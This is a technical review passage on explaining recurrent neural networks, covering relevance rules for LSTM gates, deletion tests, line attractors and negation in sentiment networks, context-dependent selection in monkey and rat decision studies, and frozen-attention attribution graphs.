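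### Adding and subtracting

The rules rank very differently on the arithmetic tasks in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. Every step of a sequence contains a random number, but only two of the numbers count, and these arrive in a separate input channel. The network must output their sum in one task and the first minus the second in the other. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with one memory cell and 17 parameters apiece, and all of them learned the task almost perfectly.

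A good explanation should give each of the two numbers a score that tracks its value, with a minus sign for the number the network subtracts, and give every other step a score of zero. The table shows the average correlation between score and value, and the share of total relevance (ignoring signs) assigned to the two numbers.

| Method | Sum: first number | Sum: second number | Sum: share | Difference: first number | Difference: second number | Difference: share |
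|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| Half and half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| Absolute | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
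| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

The test sequences had 13 or 14 steps, so a method that spread relevance evenly would give about 15 per cent to the two numbers. The proportional and absolute rules gave the numbers barely more than that on addition and matched it on subtraction.

Occlusion also does poorly on subtraction. Arras and colleagues suggest this is because the networks were trained only on sequences with two relevant numbers. Removing one creates an input unlike any in training, so the change in output may be a poor guide to how the networks process normal sequences.

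### What deleting words can show

Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they started with the words most relevant to the true class, which should lower accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they started with the least relevant words, which should raise accuracy. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting words at random and 100 is the effect of choosing them by occlusion scores based on the predicted probability.

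| Method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, using the raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute | −1 | −1 |
| Half and half | −3 | 3 |

Signal-take-all is again near the top, and the three rules that credit gates perform close to random. The test favours occlusion, which scores words much as the test does. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, also object that deletion leaves broken sentences, which may produce artefacts. Arras and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but got similar results when they replaced words with zeros instead of deleting them.

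Deleting a gating input also doesn't show whether that input adds reward itself or makes other inputs count. Suppose an episode contains the moneybag followed by three coins worth one point each. Deleting the moneybag lowers the predicted reward from 3 to 0, while deleting one coin lowers it only to 2. The test would correctly rank the moneybag first and show that its signal-take-all score of zero misses its effect. But deleting the moneybag would cause the same drop in a network that awarded three points for the moneybag and none for the coins. Deleting the coins as well would change nothing further in either network. We could tell the networks apart only by deleting the coins while keeping the moneybag.

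A high score in a deletion test therefore shows that a method finds words that matter, but not that it identifies which words they act on. It also doesn't show that the method finds gating words in particular, because the score is averaged over many sentences, some of which may contain no gating words.

Arras and colleagues also averaged the signal-take-all scores for 213 two-word phrases in which a negation made a positive word negative. The negation scored 2.5 toward the negative class and the positive word −1.4. Because the rule assigns no score to gates, the negation must have acted at least partly through the signals. But the scores would be the same whether the negation reversed the positive word or was a strongly negative word that outweighed it.

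The scores for words like "very" are just as ambiguous. They averaged 1.1 toward "very positive" before a positive word and 0.8 toward "very negative" before a negative one. This could mean that the words amplify what follows, or that they always raise the scores of both extreme classes.

### Why the rules change places

The arithmetic tasks test only whether a method finds content. The older adding problem they are based on has markers showing which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left the markers out because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. This makes sense for a test of content, but a marker is a gating input, since it has no value of its own and determines whether a number is added. Without markers, the tasks do not penalize a method for assigning no relevance to gates.

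Subtraction still involves a change of sign that depends on the network's state. The first number counts positively and the second negatively. Suppose a network outputs 0.3 for the numbers 0.9 and 0.6, but outputs 0.6 if it receives only the second. Including the first number then lowers the output by 0.3, although the test's expected score for it is 0.9. The expected score accounts for the first number's value but not its effect on the sign of the second.

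The networks also differ in what their gates receive as input. In a standard LSTM, every gate receives the current input and the previous output, so a rule that assigns relevance to gates also passes relevance to the irrelevant numbers. In the grid-world network, the input gate receives only the network's memory, so its relevance can go only to earlier events that the network has stored.

The cell input in the grid world is also always positive, so the negative signals that distort the proportional rule's shares never occur there. But negative signals can't fully explain the failures on arithmetic, because the absolute rule handles them and did about as badly. The connections to the gates seem the more likely cause.

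In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that signal-take-all's near-perfect scores on the arithmetic tasks got worse when the LSTMs had more memory cells. They suspect that larger networks also use gates to store the values of the numbers. If so, even a method meant only to trace content can't safely ignore gates. None of these experiments identifies a rule that finds both the content and the gating input in a standard LSTM.

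### Splitting the state instead

Contextual decomposition, a 2018 method for LSTMs, works forward through the network. The researcher chooses a word or phrase, and the method splits the final hidden state into two vectors, β for the contribution of that word or phrase and γ for everything else. The score for a class is the dot product of β and the class's output weights. The method uses a linear approximation of each sigmoid or tanh to separate the contributions inside it.

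Gates are a problem for any split into two parts. If the gate is β_g + γ_g and the signal is β_s + γ_s, their product is

β_g β_s + β_g γ_s + γ_g β_s + γ_g γ_s.

In the second term, the phrase gates the rest of the sentence, and in the third, the rest of the sentence gates the phrase. Both terms depend on both parts of the sentence, but a two-part split has to assign each term to one part.

On addition, contextual decomposition was as accurate as any method. On subtraction, its scores for the first number should have had a correlation of 1 with the number's value, but the correlation averaged −0.26 across the 50 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates made the linear approximation inaccurate. They also point out that subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to use its gates to remember which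 came first.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, split the prediction by time step instead. They write the update of the hidden state as h_t = α_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + h̃_t, where α_t is the share of the old state that the network keeps and h̃_t is what the current word adds. The word's score is

S(x_t) = W_c[(h_t − α_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) ⊙ α_{t+1} ⊙ … ⊙ α_T],

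where W_c holds the output weights for class c. The formula is exact for gated recurrent units, or GRUs, which are a simpler relative of the LSTM, and approximate for LSTMs.

The words that set the later gates get no credit for scaling a word's score, as under signal-take-all. An earlier word can also change what the current word adds to the state, and the formula credits that change to the current word.

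Du and colleagues criticize word-level scores because they don't show that "not" reverses "dislike" in "I do not dislike cabin cruisers". They instead score "not dislike" as a phrase. However, the intermediate terms in their phrase formula cancel, so the phrase's score is exactly the sum of its words' scores. It can correctly show that the phrase is positive, but it adds no information about how one word changed the other.

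### Subjects and verbs

In one of their tests, Poerner and colleagues used unaltered sentences. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the prediction should depend on the subject, "children", rather than on the closer noun, "telescope". An explanation passes if it assigns the most relevance to the subject.

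They ran this test on about 1.4 million correct predictions. For the LSTM, LRP and single-word occlusion each chose the subject 86 per cent of the time, DeepLIFT 85 per cent, integrated gradients 78 per cent and gradient times input 73 per cent. Always choosing the last word before the verb gave 66 per cent.

Poerner and colleagues treated gates as fixed weights in both LRP and DeepLIFT, which amounts to signal-take-all, because earlier experiments suggested that LRP works badly on LSTMs when gates receive relevance. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues call those experiments inconclusive because the experiments used ordinary gradients at the products and so did not keep total relevance constant.

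Like the arithmetic tasks, this test scores explanations on whether they find content, in this case the subject, which determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The network may also use "with" as a sign that the next noun is not the subject, but an explanation that chose "with" would fail. Poerner and colleagues note that "few" is a reasonable clue that a verb will be plural, although the test counts "few" as wrong when it isn't the subject. We therefore can't tell from signal-take-all's high scores whether it would find a word that kept the wrong noun from affecting the verb.

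### Early inputs fade

A gating input often comes long before the inputs it affects. This is a problem for gradient methods, because the slope of the output with respect to an early input can almost vanish even when the network uses that input. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, using saliency, the absolute value of that slope.

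The slope contains a factor for every later time step. Ismail and colleagues argue that if the effects passing through the recurrent weights vanish, this factor is approximately o_t(1 − tanh²(c_t))f_t. This approximation overstates how fast stored content fades, because the output gate and the tanh act only on what leaves the cell. Even so, the forget gate of 0.9 from the earlier example would by itself leave only about half a per cent of the slope after 50 steps.

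One test used sequences of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. A block of ones, covering certain features for part of the sequence, was added in one class and subtracted in the other. The overlap between the saliency map and the data was then scored from 0 to 1. When the block was in the last 30 steps, the LSTM classified every sequence correctly and the overlap was 0.019. When it was in the middle, accuracy was still 98.6 per cent, but the overlap was 0.000. The overlap was also 0.000 with the block at the beginning, but there the LSTM was only 53.4 per cent accurate, so it had learned hardly anything that a saliency map could show.

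Their remedy, input-cell attention, gives the cell at each step a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which creates a direct path back to early inputs. The overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three positions, and the network's accuracy was perfect. However, the remedy changes the network rather than the attribution method, so the new saliency maps don't explain the original LSTM.

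Brain scans gave more direct evidence that the LSTM's saliency maps missed inputs it used. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording that ended with a rest period. When the researchers tested the rest period alone, it was useless for identifying the task. Yet more than 70 per cent of the top tenth of inputs in the LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the inputs selected using the modified network's saliency map lowered it by 6 per cent.

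### When the network learns a different rule

A network may learn a different rule from the one used to build its task. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, trained a GRU with a single hidden unit to classify long sequences in which only the first three inputs mattered, and it reached 98.94 per cent accuracy. Integrated gradients gave the three inputs scores of 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2, which fits the task's design. But when the researchers replaced the third input with random values, none of a million predictions changed and the average error stayed the same. The network apparently didn't use the third input, so a test based on the task's rule would have counted a wrong explanation as correct.

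Replacing one input at a time can also mislead, because when several inputs carry the same information, replacing any one of them can leave the prediction unchanged. Replacing the first input changed only 1,956 of the million predictions, and replacing the second changed 9.

Researchers may also disagree about the right answer even when they know the exact function. For y = ab with a reference of 2 for both inputs, integrated gradients gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because a has the same value in both cases. They propose averaging an input's effect over the values of the other inputs instead. But raising a by one adds more to y when b is larger, and their average would hide this modulation, just as the flat tuning curve did in the sign-flip example.

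### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers who test attribution on time series still often build datasets with known answers. They plant the relevant inputs when generating the data, then check the attribution scores against those inputs' positions. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) gives a good reason for this: tests that alter real data depend on judgement calls about how to alter it.

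Many planted answers, however, involve no gating. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a Python package that adds a short pattern to a background signal and records where the pattern is. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses a similar design and deliberately leaves out complex dependencies over time to isolate other effects. In data like these, no planted input determines whether another one matters, so a method could get a perfect score without ever crediting a gating input.

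Two older datasets still in use more closely resemble the moneybag case. *TIMING* (2025) describes Switch-Feature, where a hidden state with three possible values affects both the averages of three features and the probability of the label. It also uses State, whose features depend on a hidden state that switches between two values.

These datasets could test whether a method finds the inputs that reveal the current state, but only if the answer key includes those inputs. If the key listed only the feature that drives the label in each state, a method could again score well by finding content alone. A complete key is harder to write here than for the moneybag, because the hidden state is not an input. A network has to infer it from the features, and the evidence may be spread over many time steps.

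## How do recurrent networks change the effect of an input?

A researcher who builds the labeling rule into a dataset knows which inputs determine the label, but not how a trained network responds differently to the same input in different contexts. To find out, several groups have reverse-engineered trained networks, and they have studied two cases closely. In one, a network reads reviews, and "not" changes the effect of "bad". In the other, a network or an animal has to use one kind of evidence and ignore another, depending on a cue.

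### A running total of word values

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then searched each network for fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same when there is no input. Starting from states that the network had visited while reading test reviews, they adjusted the state h to minimize

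q = (1/N)‖h − F(h, 0)‖²,

where N is the number of units and F is the network's update. They kept the states where q fell below 10⁻⁸, about 500 for each network. These near-fixed points lay along a single curve that ran from negative predictions at one end to positive predictions at the other.

A row of fixed points like this is called a line attractor. A push along the line lasts, because the state can rest at any point on it, while a push away from the line fades. The position on the line can therefore store a running total. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, words such as "amazing" moved the state toward the positive end, words such as "horrible" toward the negative end, and neutral words barely moved it.

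Close to a fixed point, the update is approximately linear:

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t.

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point and J_inp is the input Jacobian. J_rec, the recurrent Jacobian, contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. A word that comes k steps before the end changes the final state by (J_rec)ᵏ J_inp x. Most of this change dies out as k grows, and what remains is approximately

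r (ℓ · J_inp x),

where r is the direction of the line. The vector ℓ determines how much of the word's initial push ends up as movement along the line. (In technical terms, r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors of J_rec whose eigenvalue is closest to 1.) The slowest-fading pattern in the LSTM lasted about 1,000 steps, and the average review was only about 175 words long, so early words still counted at the end.

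In this approximation, a word has the same effect whatever comes before it, and the effects of the words add up. The network would then do no better than a bag-of-words model, which sums a fixed weight for each word. A GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on Yelp reviews did do better, classifying 95.84 per cent of test reviews correctly, compared with 93.57 per cent for a bag-of-words model. When they shuffled the words in each test review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, which brought it close to that of the bag-of-words model. The GRU was therefore using word order, which the bag-of-words model ignores.

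### How "not" changes the next word

To see what the line attractor leaves out, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained a GRU on a toy language they had designed. Five of its words, similar to "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", had values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The language also had two modifiers. One, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and the other, like "not", reversed the sign of the next four. The network read random sequences of 50 words and had to output the running total at every step.

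This network also had a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. The modifiers pushed the state off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", which is exactly how long each modifier applied. While the state was off the line, the input Jacobian was different, so the next word changed the total by a different amount.

Nobody has a complete list of the words that act as modifiers in real reviews, so the researchers needed a way to find them. They started from a state h* on the line, gave the network one word, and compared the input Jacobian before and after:

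ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*), where h_mod = F(h*, x_mod).

Here x_mod is the word being tested and h_mod is the state it leads to. The researchers measured the change in the Jacobian for each of the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). A few words had far larger values than the rest. Those above the cutoff of 0.1 included "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Zero" makes sense in a review that gives "zero stars". "Poisoning" is harder to explain, although the norm counts every change in the Jacobian, including changes that never affect the output.

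A modifier's "barcode" keeps only the changes that affect the output. For each word x that might come next, it gives

barcode(x) = w · ΔJ_inp x,

where w contains the weights that convert the hidden state into the prediction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated this for 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. After "the", the values were all close to zero. After "extremely", they were positive for positive words and negative for negative words, so both kinds of word had a stronger effect. After "not", the pattern was roughly the opposite.

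The barcode is a linear version of the four-point difference that measures interactions. It is the effect of "bad" after "not" minus the effect of "bad" on its own. In the toy language, "bad" lowers the total by 1 on its own and raises it by 1 after "not", so the difference is 2. Unlike an interaction score, the barcode has a direction, because "not" has already changed the state when the network reads "bad".

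Barcodes can also show whether a negation reverses the effect of the next word or merely outweighs it, which Arras and colleagues' relevance scores could not. A word that only adds a negative amount to the total doesn't alter the effect of the next word, so its barcode is zero. The barcode of "not" is clearly nonzero, and its sign depends on which word follows. However, the barcode covers only the immediate change in the output. Part of a word's effect fades over the next few dozen steps, so the lasting change may be different.

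### States that the main components did not show

Next, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states that followed each modifier word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They considered only directions perpendicular to the line attractor. Two components explained 96.2 per cent of the variance, so the modifier states lay almost in a plane. The states that followed negations were in one part of the plane, and those that followed intensifiers were in another.

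After a modifier, the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. The average time constants along the two components were 2.6 and 4.3 words. If the decay is exponential, 15 and 31 per cent of the displacement remain along the two components respectively after five neutral words, and 2 and 10 per cent after ten. The effect of "not" therefore wears off over roughly the length of a clause, which the researchers report agrees with human judgements of how far a negation reaches.

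The first two principal components of the network's overall activity did not contain these states, and the researchers found them only by looking for changes in the input Jacobian. The first principal components capture the directions with the most variance, and most of the variance in these networks comes from movement along the line. In the Yelp LSTM from the 2019 study, the first two or three components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden state, but a researcher who kept only those components could still discard the activity that handles negation.

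To test whether the network depended on these states, the researchers removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step while the GRU processed the test reviews. In their example sentences, "not" and "extremely" stopped having any effect, but the network still added up the values of ordinary words. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions made almost no difference, which is good evidence that these particular directions carry the effect of context.

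The change in the Jacobian also had a simple form. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated it as

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [(h_mod − h*) · m_p] A_p.

The number in square brackets measures how far the state has moved in the direction m_p, and the fixed matrix A_p describes how the effects of words change along that direction. The number scales the matrix as a gate scales a signal. One such term captured 83 per cent of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifier words, two captured 96 per cent, and three 98 per cent.

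They then added modifiers to the bag-of-words model. When each modifier could only rescale the usual weights of the words that followed, accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 94.76 per cent, closing about half of the gap with the GRU. Giving modified words their own weights raised accuracy to 95.40 per cent, so the GRU's advantage came from more than reversing or rescaling each word's usual weight. Adding terms for the beginning and end of a review raised it to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the original gap.

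Those last terms reflect the extra weight of words near the beginning and end of a review, but only the emphasis at the beginning is state-dependent modulation. The GRU's initial state was off the line, in a position where the barcode resembled that of "extremely". Removing the modifier directions from the initial state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. Words near the end counted for more because a word's effect on the output started large and shrank over about 50 steps, and the review ended before the effects of the last words could shrink. A purely linear network could also give more weight to the last words, since this emphasis depends on the number of steps left rather than on what the network has read.

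The researchers found the same kind of modifier states in an LSTM and another gated network, but not in a plain recurrent network without gates, which barely distinguished "awesome" from "not awesome". They suspect that plain networks can do this task but are hard to train on it. This seems likely, because the slope of even a single tanh unit depends on its previous state.

### Selecting evidence without blocking it

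The word "not" changes the network's immediate response to the next word. A network can also have exactly the same immediate response to an input in two contexts but use that response differently afterward. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* that the brain does this when it has to choose between two kinds of evidence.

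The researchers showed two monkeys a cloud of moving, coloured dots, with a cue indicating whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The same dots could therefore require opposite responses in the two contexts. During the task, the researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to select eye movements. Individual neurons typically responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the upcoming choice, so the researchers used regression to find an axis, or pattern of activity across the population, for each of these four variables.

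The recordings didn't fit the common explanation that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion the monkey was supposed to ignore moved the population's activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion it was supposed to use, yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the choice. The motion and choice axes also each kept nearly the same direction in both contexts, which counted against models where context rotates one of them. The colour results supported these conclusions in only one of the two monkeys. In the other, early filtering of colour remained possible.

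Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received motion, colour and context inputs, and context did not change the strength of the motion or colour signals. They proposed, based on how this network worked, that selection happens in the recurrent dynamics. The network had a line attractor for the accumulated evidence and a "selection vector" that determined how much of each input ended up on the line, as the vector ℓ does in the sentiment network.

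A network with only two state variables can show how this works. Let c be the evidence accumulated toward a choice and e the most recent evidence:

c_{t+1} = c_t + k e_t, e_{t+1} = 0.5 e_t.

A pulse of motion sets e to 1, and e then decays to 0.5, 0.25 and so on, whether or not motion is relevant. If motion is relevant, k is 0.5, so c rises by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and approaches a total of 1. If motion is irrelevant, k is 0 and c does not change. A unit that carries e has the same selectivity for motion in both contexts, so measuring its tuning separately in each would not reveal that motion affects the choice in only one of them.

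The change in the input Jacobian, ΔJ_inp, wouldn't reveal this modulation either. It is zero because the pulse has the same immediate effect on the state in both contexts. The recurrent Jacobian does change, and this changes the selection vector, which is (1, 1) when motion is relevant and (1, 0) when it isn't. To detect this kind of modulation, a researcher has to follow the pulse for several steps or calculate the selection vector.

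### Three mechanisms behind similar recordings

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed that a changing selection vector is only one of three possible mechanisms. In the linear approximation, a pulse's lasting effect on the choice is s · i, where s is the selection vector and i is the immediate push that the pulse gives to the state. Context can change either one. If Δ is the difference between the two contexts and a bar is the average over them, then

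Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī.

The first term is input modulation, which Pagan and colleagues call direct if the push changes along the choice axis and indirect if the push changes at right angles to that axis. The second term is selection vector modulation, as in the two-variable network.

To compare the three mechanisms, we can add a relay m to the example. The table lists each vector in the order (c, e, m).

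| Mechanism | Push when relevant | Push when irrelevant | Selection vector when relevant | Selection vector when irrelevant | Difference between contexts on the choice axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Builds up gradually |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | Builds up gradually |
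| Direct input modulation | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Immediate |

In every row, the pulse eventually moves c by 1 if it is relevant and by 0 if it isn't, and it pushes e equally in both contexts. Units that carry e would therefore appear unaffected by context under all three mechanisms. The mechanisms differ only in the relay and in when c changes.

Pagan and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks. They built networks with any chosen mixture of the three mechanisms, and all of them produced average population trajectories that resembled the recordings from monkeys and rats, so these trajectories can't be used to identify which mechanism a brain uses. They do rule out a complete block on irrelevant evidence, but not subtler changes to the input.

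When the researchers trained 1,000 networks on the task, the solutions varied much less, and most networks relied mainly on selection vector modulation. This agreed with the solution Mante and colleagues had found, but the narrow range also means that trained networks may be a biased guide to what brains do.

The original analysis could not have detected input modulation because it described each unit by its total input before the nonlinearity. For a tanh unit, an input x adds w·x to that total in every state, and its effect depends on the state only after the tanh is applied. Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis using the units' outputs, which made input modulation detectable, and still found that selection vector modulation dominated. As with the sigmoid classifier earlier, whether context appears to modulate an input depends on which quantity the researcher treats as the response.

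To distinguish the mechanisms in animals, the researchers played rats 1.3 seconds of brief tones, each from the left or the right and high or low in pitch. In one context the rat had to report whether more tones came from the left or the right, and in the other whether more were high or low. Because the tones came at random but known times, the researchers could estimate the average effect of a single tone on neural activity.

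In some rats, the difference between contexts appeared on the choice axis almost immediately after a tone, while in others it built up slowly. In some rats, the timing even differed between location and pitch, although all the rats performed the task well. If the difference is immediate, context should change the influence of early and late tones on the rat's choice equally, but if it builds up slowly, a relevant tone just before the decision has little time to gain an advantage over an irrelevant one. Data from seven rats fitted this prediction, with the predicted negative correlation (−0.73) between the neural and behavioural measures. The two measures came from different tones, so shared noise from individual tones can't explain the result.

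The timing test can't separate selection vector modulation from indirect input modulation, because both build up gradually. Pagan and colleagues say that separating them would require estimating the selection vector, probably from recordings of many neurons at once. They also acknowledge that very fast recurrent dynamics could look like direct input modulation.

### Does the irrelevant evidence matter if it is there?

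Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, question whether irrelevant evidence really escapes suppression. They argue that regression finds activity that correlates with motion, which need not be the activity that affects the choice. Their alternative is to fit a small circuit to the recordings:

y = Qx, dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u).

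The vector y contains the activity of the recorded units, and x contains the activity of a small circuit of nodes that influence one another through the connections w_rec. The inputs are u, f replaces negative values with zero, and Q maps the activity of the nodes onto the units. The circuit must also perform the task itself.

They first applied this to a trained network of 50 units, using a circuit of eight nodes, with two each for context, motion, colour and the choice. The circuit explained 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity, and its connections were easy to interpret. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. This matches the old idea that context suppresses irrelevant evidence, except that the suppression happens inside the circuit that makes the decision rather than before it.

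A good fit doesn't prove that the network works this way, so Langdon and Engel changed the original network. When they weakened the connections that corresponded to the inhibition of the colour nodes, colour influenced the network's choices even when the network was supposed to report motion, as the small circuit predicted. They also trained a linear decoder to read motion from the network's activity. Along the decoder's axis, the motion signal was as strong when motion was irrelevant as when it was relevant. But pushing the activity along this axis hardly changed the network's choices, while a push of the same size along the small circuit's motion axis clearly shifted them.

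This comparison supports their warning about decoders. The decoder correctly identified a pattern that tracked motion in both contexts, but the pattern had little influence on the choice. A researcher could correctly label the pattern "motion" but mistakenly expect it to drive the decision.

They then fitted the small circuit to Mante and colleagues' monkey recordings, though they could not change the connections in the monkeys' brains. The circuit's motion and colour axes showed clear suppression of irrelevant evidence in both monkeys. When they removed the connections between the circuit's nodes, the fitted axes showed much less suppression, in line with earlier regression analyses. For example, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) concluded in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that the prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant evidence.

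Both patterns could be present in the same neurons, and the monkey data aren't enough to determine which of them influences the choice. The small circuit's axes accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7 per cent in the other's, although this was more than without connections between nodes. When the two kinds of evidence pointed to opposite choices and the monkey answered wrongly, the irrelevant evidence was less suppressed than on correct trials. This result favours suppression, because it is what should happen if errors come from a failure to suppress irrelevant evidence, but it is a correlation and doesn't establish cause.

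Langdon and Engel disagree with Mante and colleagues less than it first appears, because they also found a selection vector in their own networks and regard it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The selection vector describes how the network responds to a small perturbation, and the inhibitory connections produce that response. Researchers could still disagree about whether context mainly changes the recurrent dynamics or the inputs. If inhibition keeps a node at zero, that node no longer responds to its own input, which looks more like input modulation in Pagan and colleagues' terms.

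Another analysis of prefrontal recordings suggests that existing data can't resolve this. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two linear models to monkeys' neural responses. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as one in which context subtly changed the inputs.

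### When one label is enough

These cases show that a recurrent network can change the effect of an input, but not that fixed labels are usually wrong. A bag-of-words model is the extreme case of fixed labels, and on Yelp it was only 2.27 percentage points behind the GRU. The results on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also report, are even closer:

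| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Plain recurrent network | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| Update gate network | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On IMDB, fixed word weights did about as well as three of the four recurrent networks. So "amazing is positive" and "horrible is negative" describe the words' effects well when the task is to predict whether a whole review is positive.

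Accuracy on whole reviews understates how often context matters, though. If a model treats "not bad" as negative, the other opinion words in the review will usually outweigh the mistake. They don't help a researcher explain the network's response to that particular phrase, where the fixed label for "bad" has the wrong sign, however well it works on average. The near tie on IMDB also doesn't show that those networks ignored context, since a network can respond to context without becoming more accurate.

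Fixed labels can also work well for directions in a network's activity. In the sentiment networks, the position on the line attractor represents the running total, and this description remains useful even while "not" changes what the next word adds. In the rats, the choice axes in the two contexts differed by only 1.6 degrees on average, and the difference was not statistically significant in six of the seven animals. But Pagan and colleagues cite a study of monkeys' parietal cortex in which the choice axis did rotate between contexts.

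Individual units are harder to label than directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that a few units in recurrent language networks seem to track something meaningful, but most have no clear interpretation, so they analysed the hidden state as a whole. Even a unit with a clear and stable label may vary in its effect. In both contexts of the two-variable example, "responds to motion" perfectly describes the unit that carries e, but we would still need to know k to say whether the motion will influence the choice.

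## What is lost when attention and selection are held fixed?

The recurrent networks that researchers have reverse-engineered were small enough to follow from state to state. Current language and vision models are much larger. To trace how one input affects their output, researchers usually hold the gates fixed. They run the network on one input, record the attention weights or selection parameters, and then treat those values as constants.

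With its attention weights frozen, an attention layer is linear, so its output is a sum of contributions from each position. Suppose the layer gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 to two positions in a text, and the vectors at those positions have values of 3 and −1 along some direction. The positions then contribute 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 and 0.12 × (−1) = −0.12, which add up to the layer's output of 2.52 in that direction. The same holds through a stack of such layers, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. However, as under the signal-take-all rule, whatever set the weights gets no credit.

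### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents attribution graphs for two language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with attention held fixed. Besides attention layers, a Transformer contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from features, only about a hundred of which are active at each position. Many of these features match a concept that a person can name.

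That left two sources of nonlinearity between features: the attention patterns and the numbers by which normalization layers divide. The researchers froze both at their values for the prompt under study. The total input to a feature t, before its activation threshold, is then a plain sum over earlier features:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of feature s and w_{s→t} is its frozen effect on t. Each term is an edge in the graph. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and with them the graph matches the model's output exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee a match in mechanism. They compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and can diverge from it further away.

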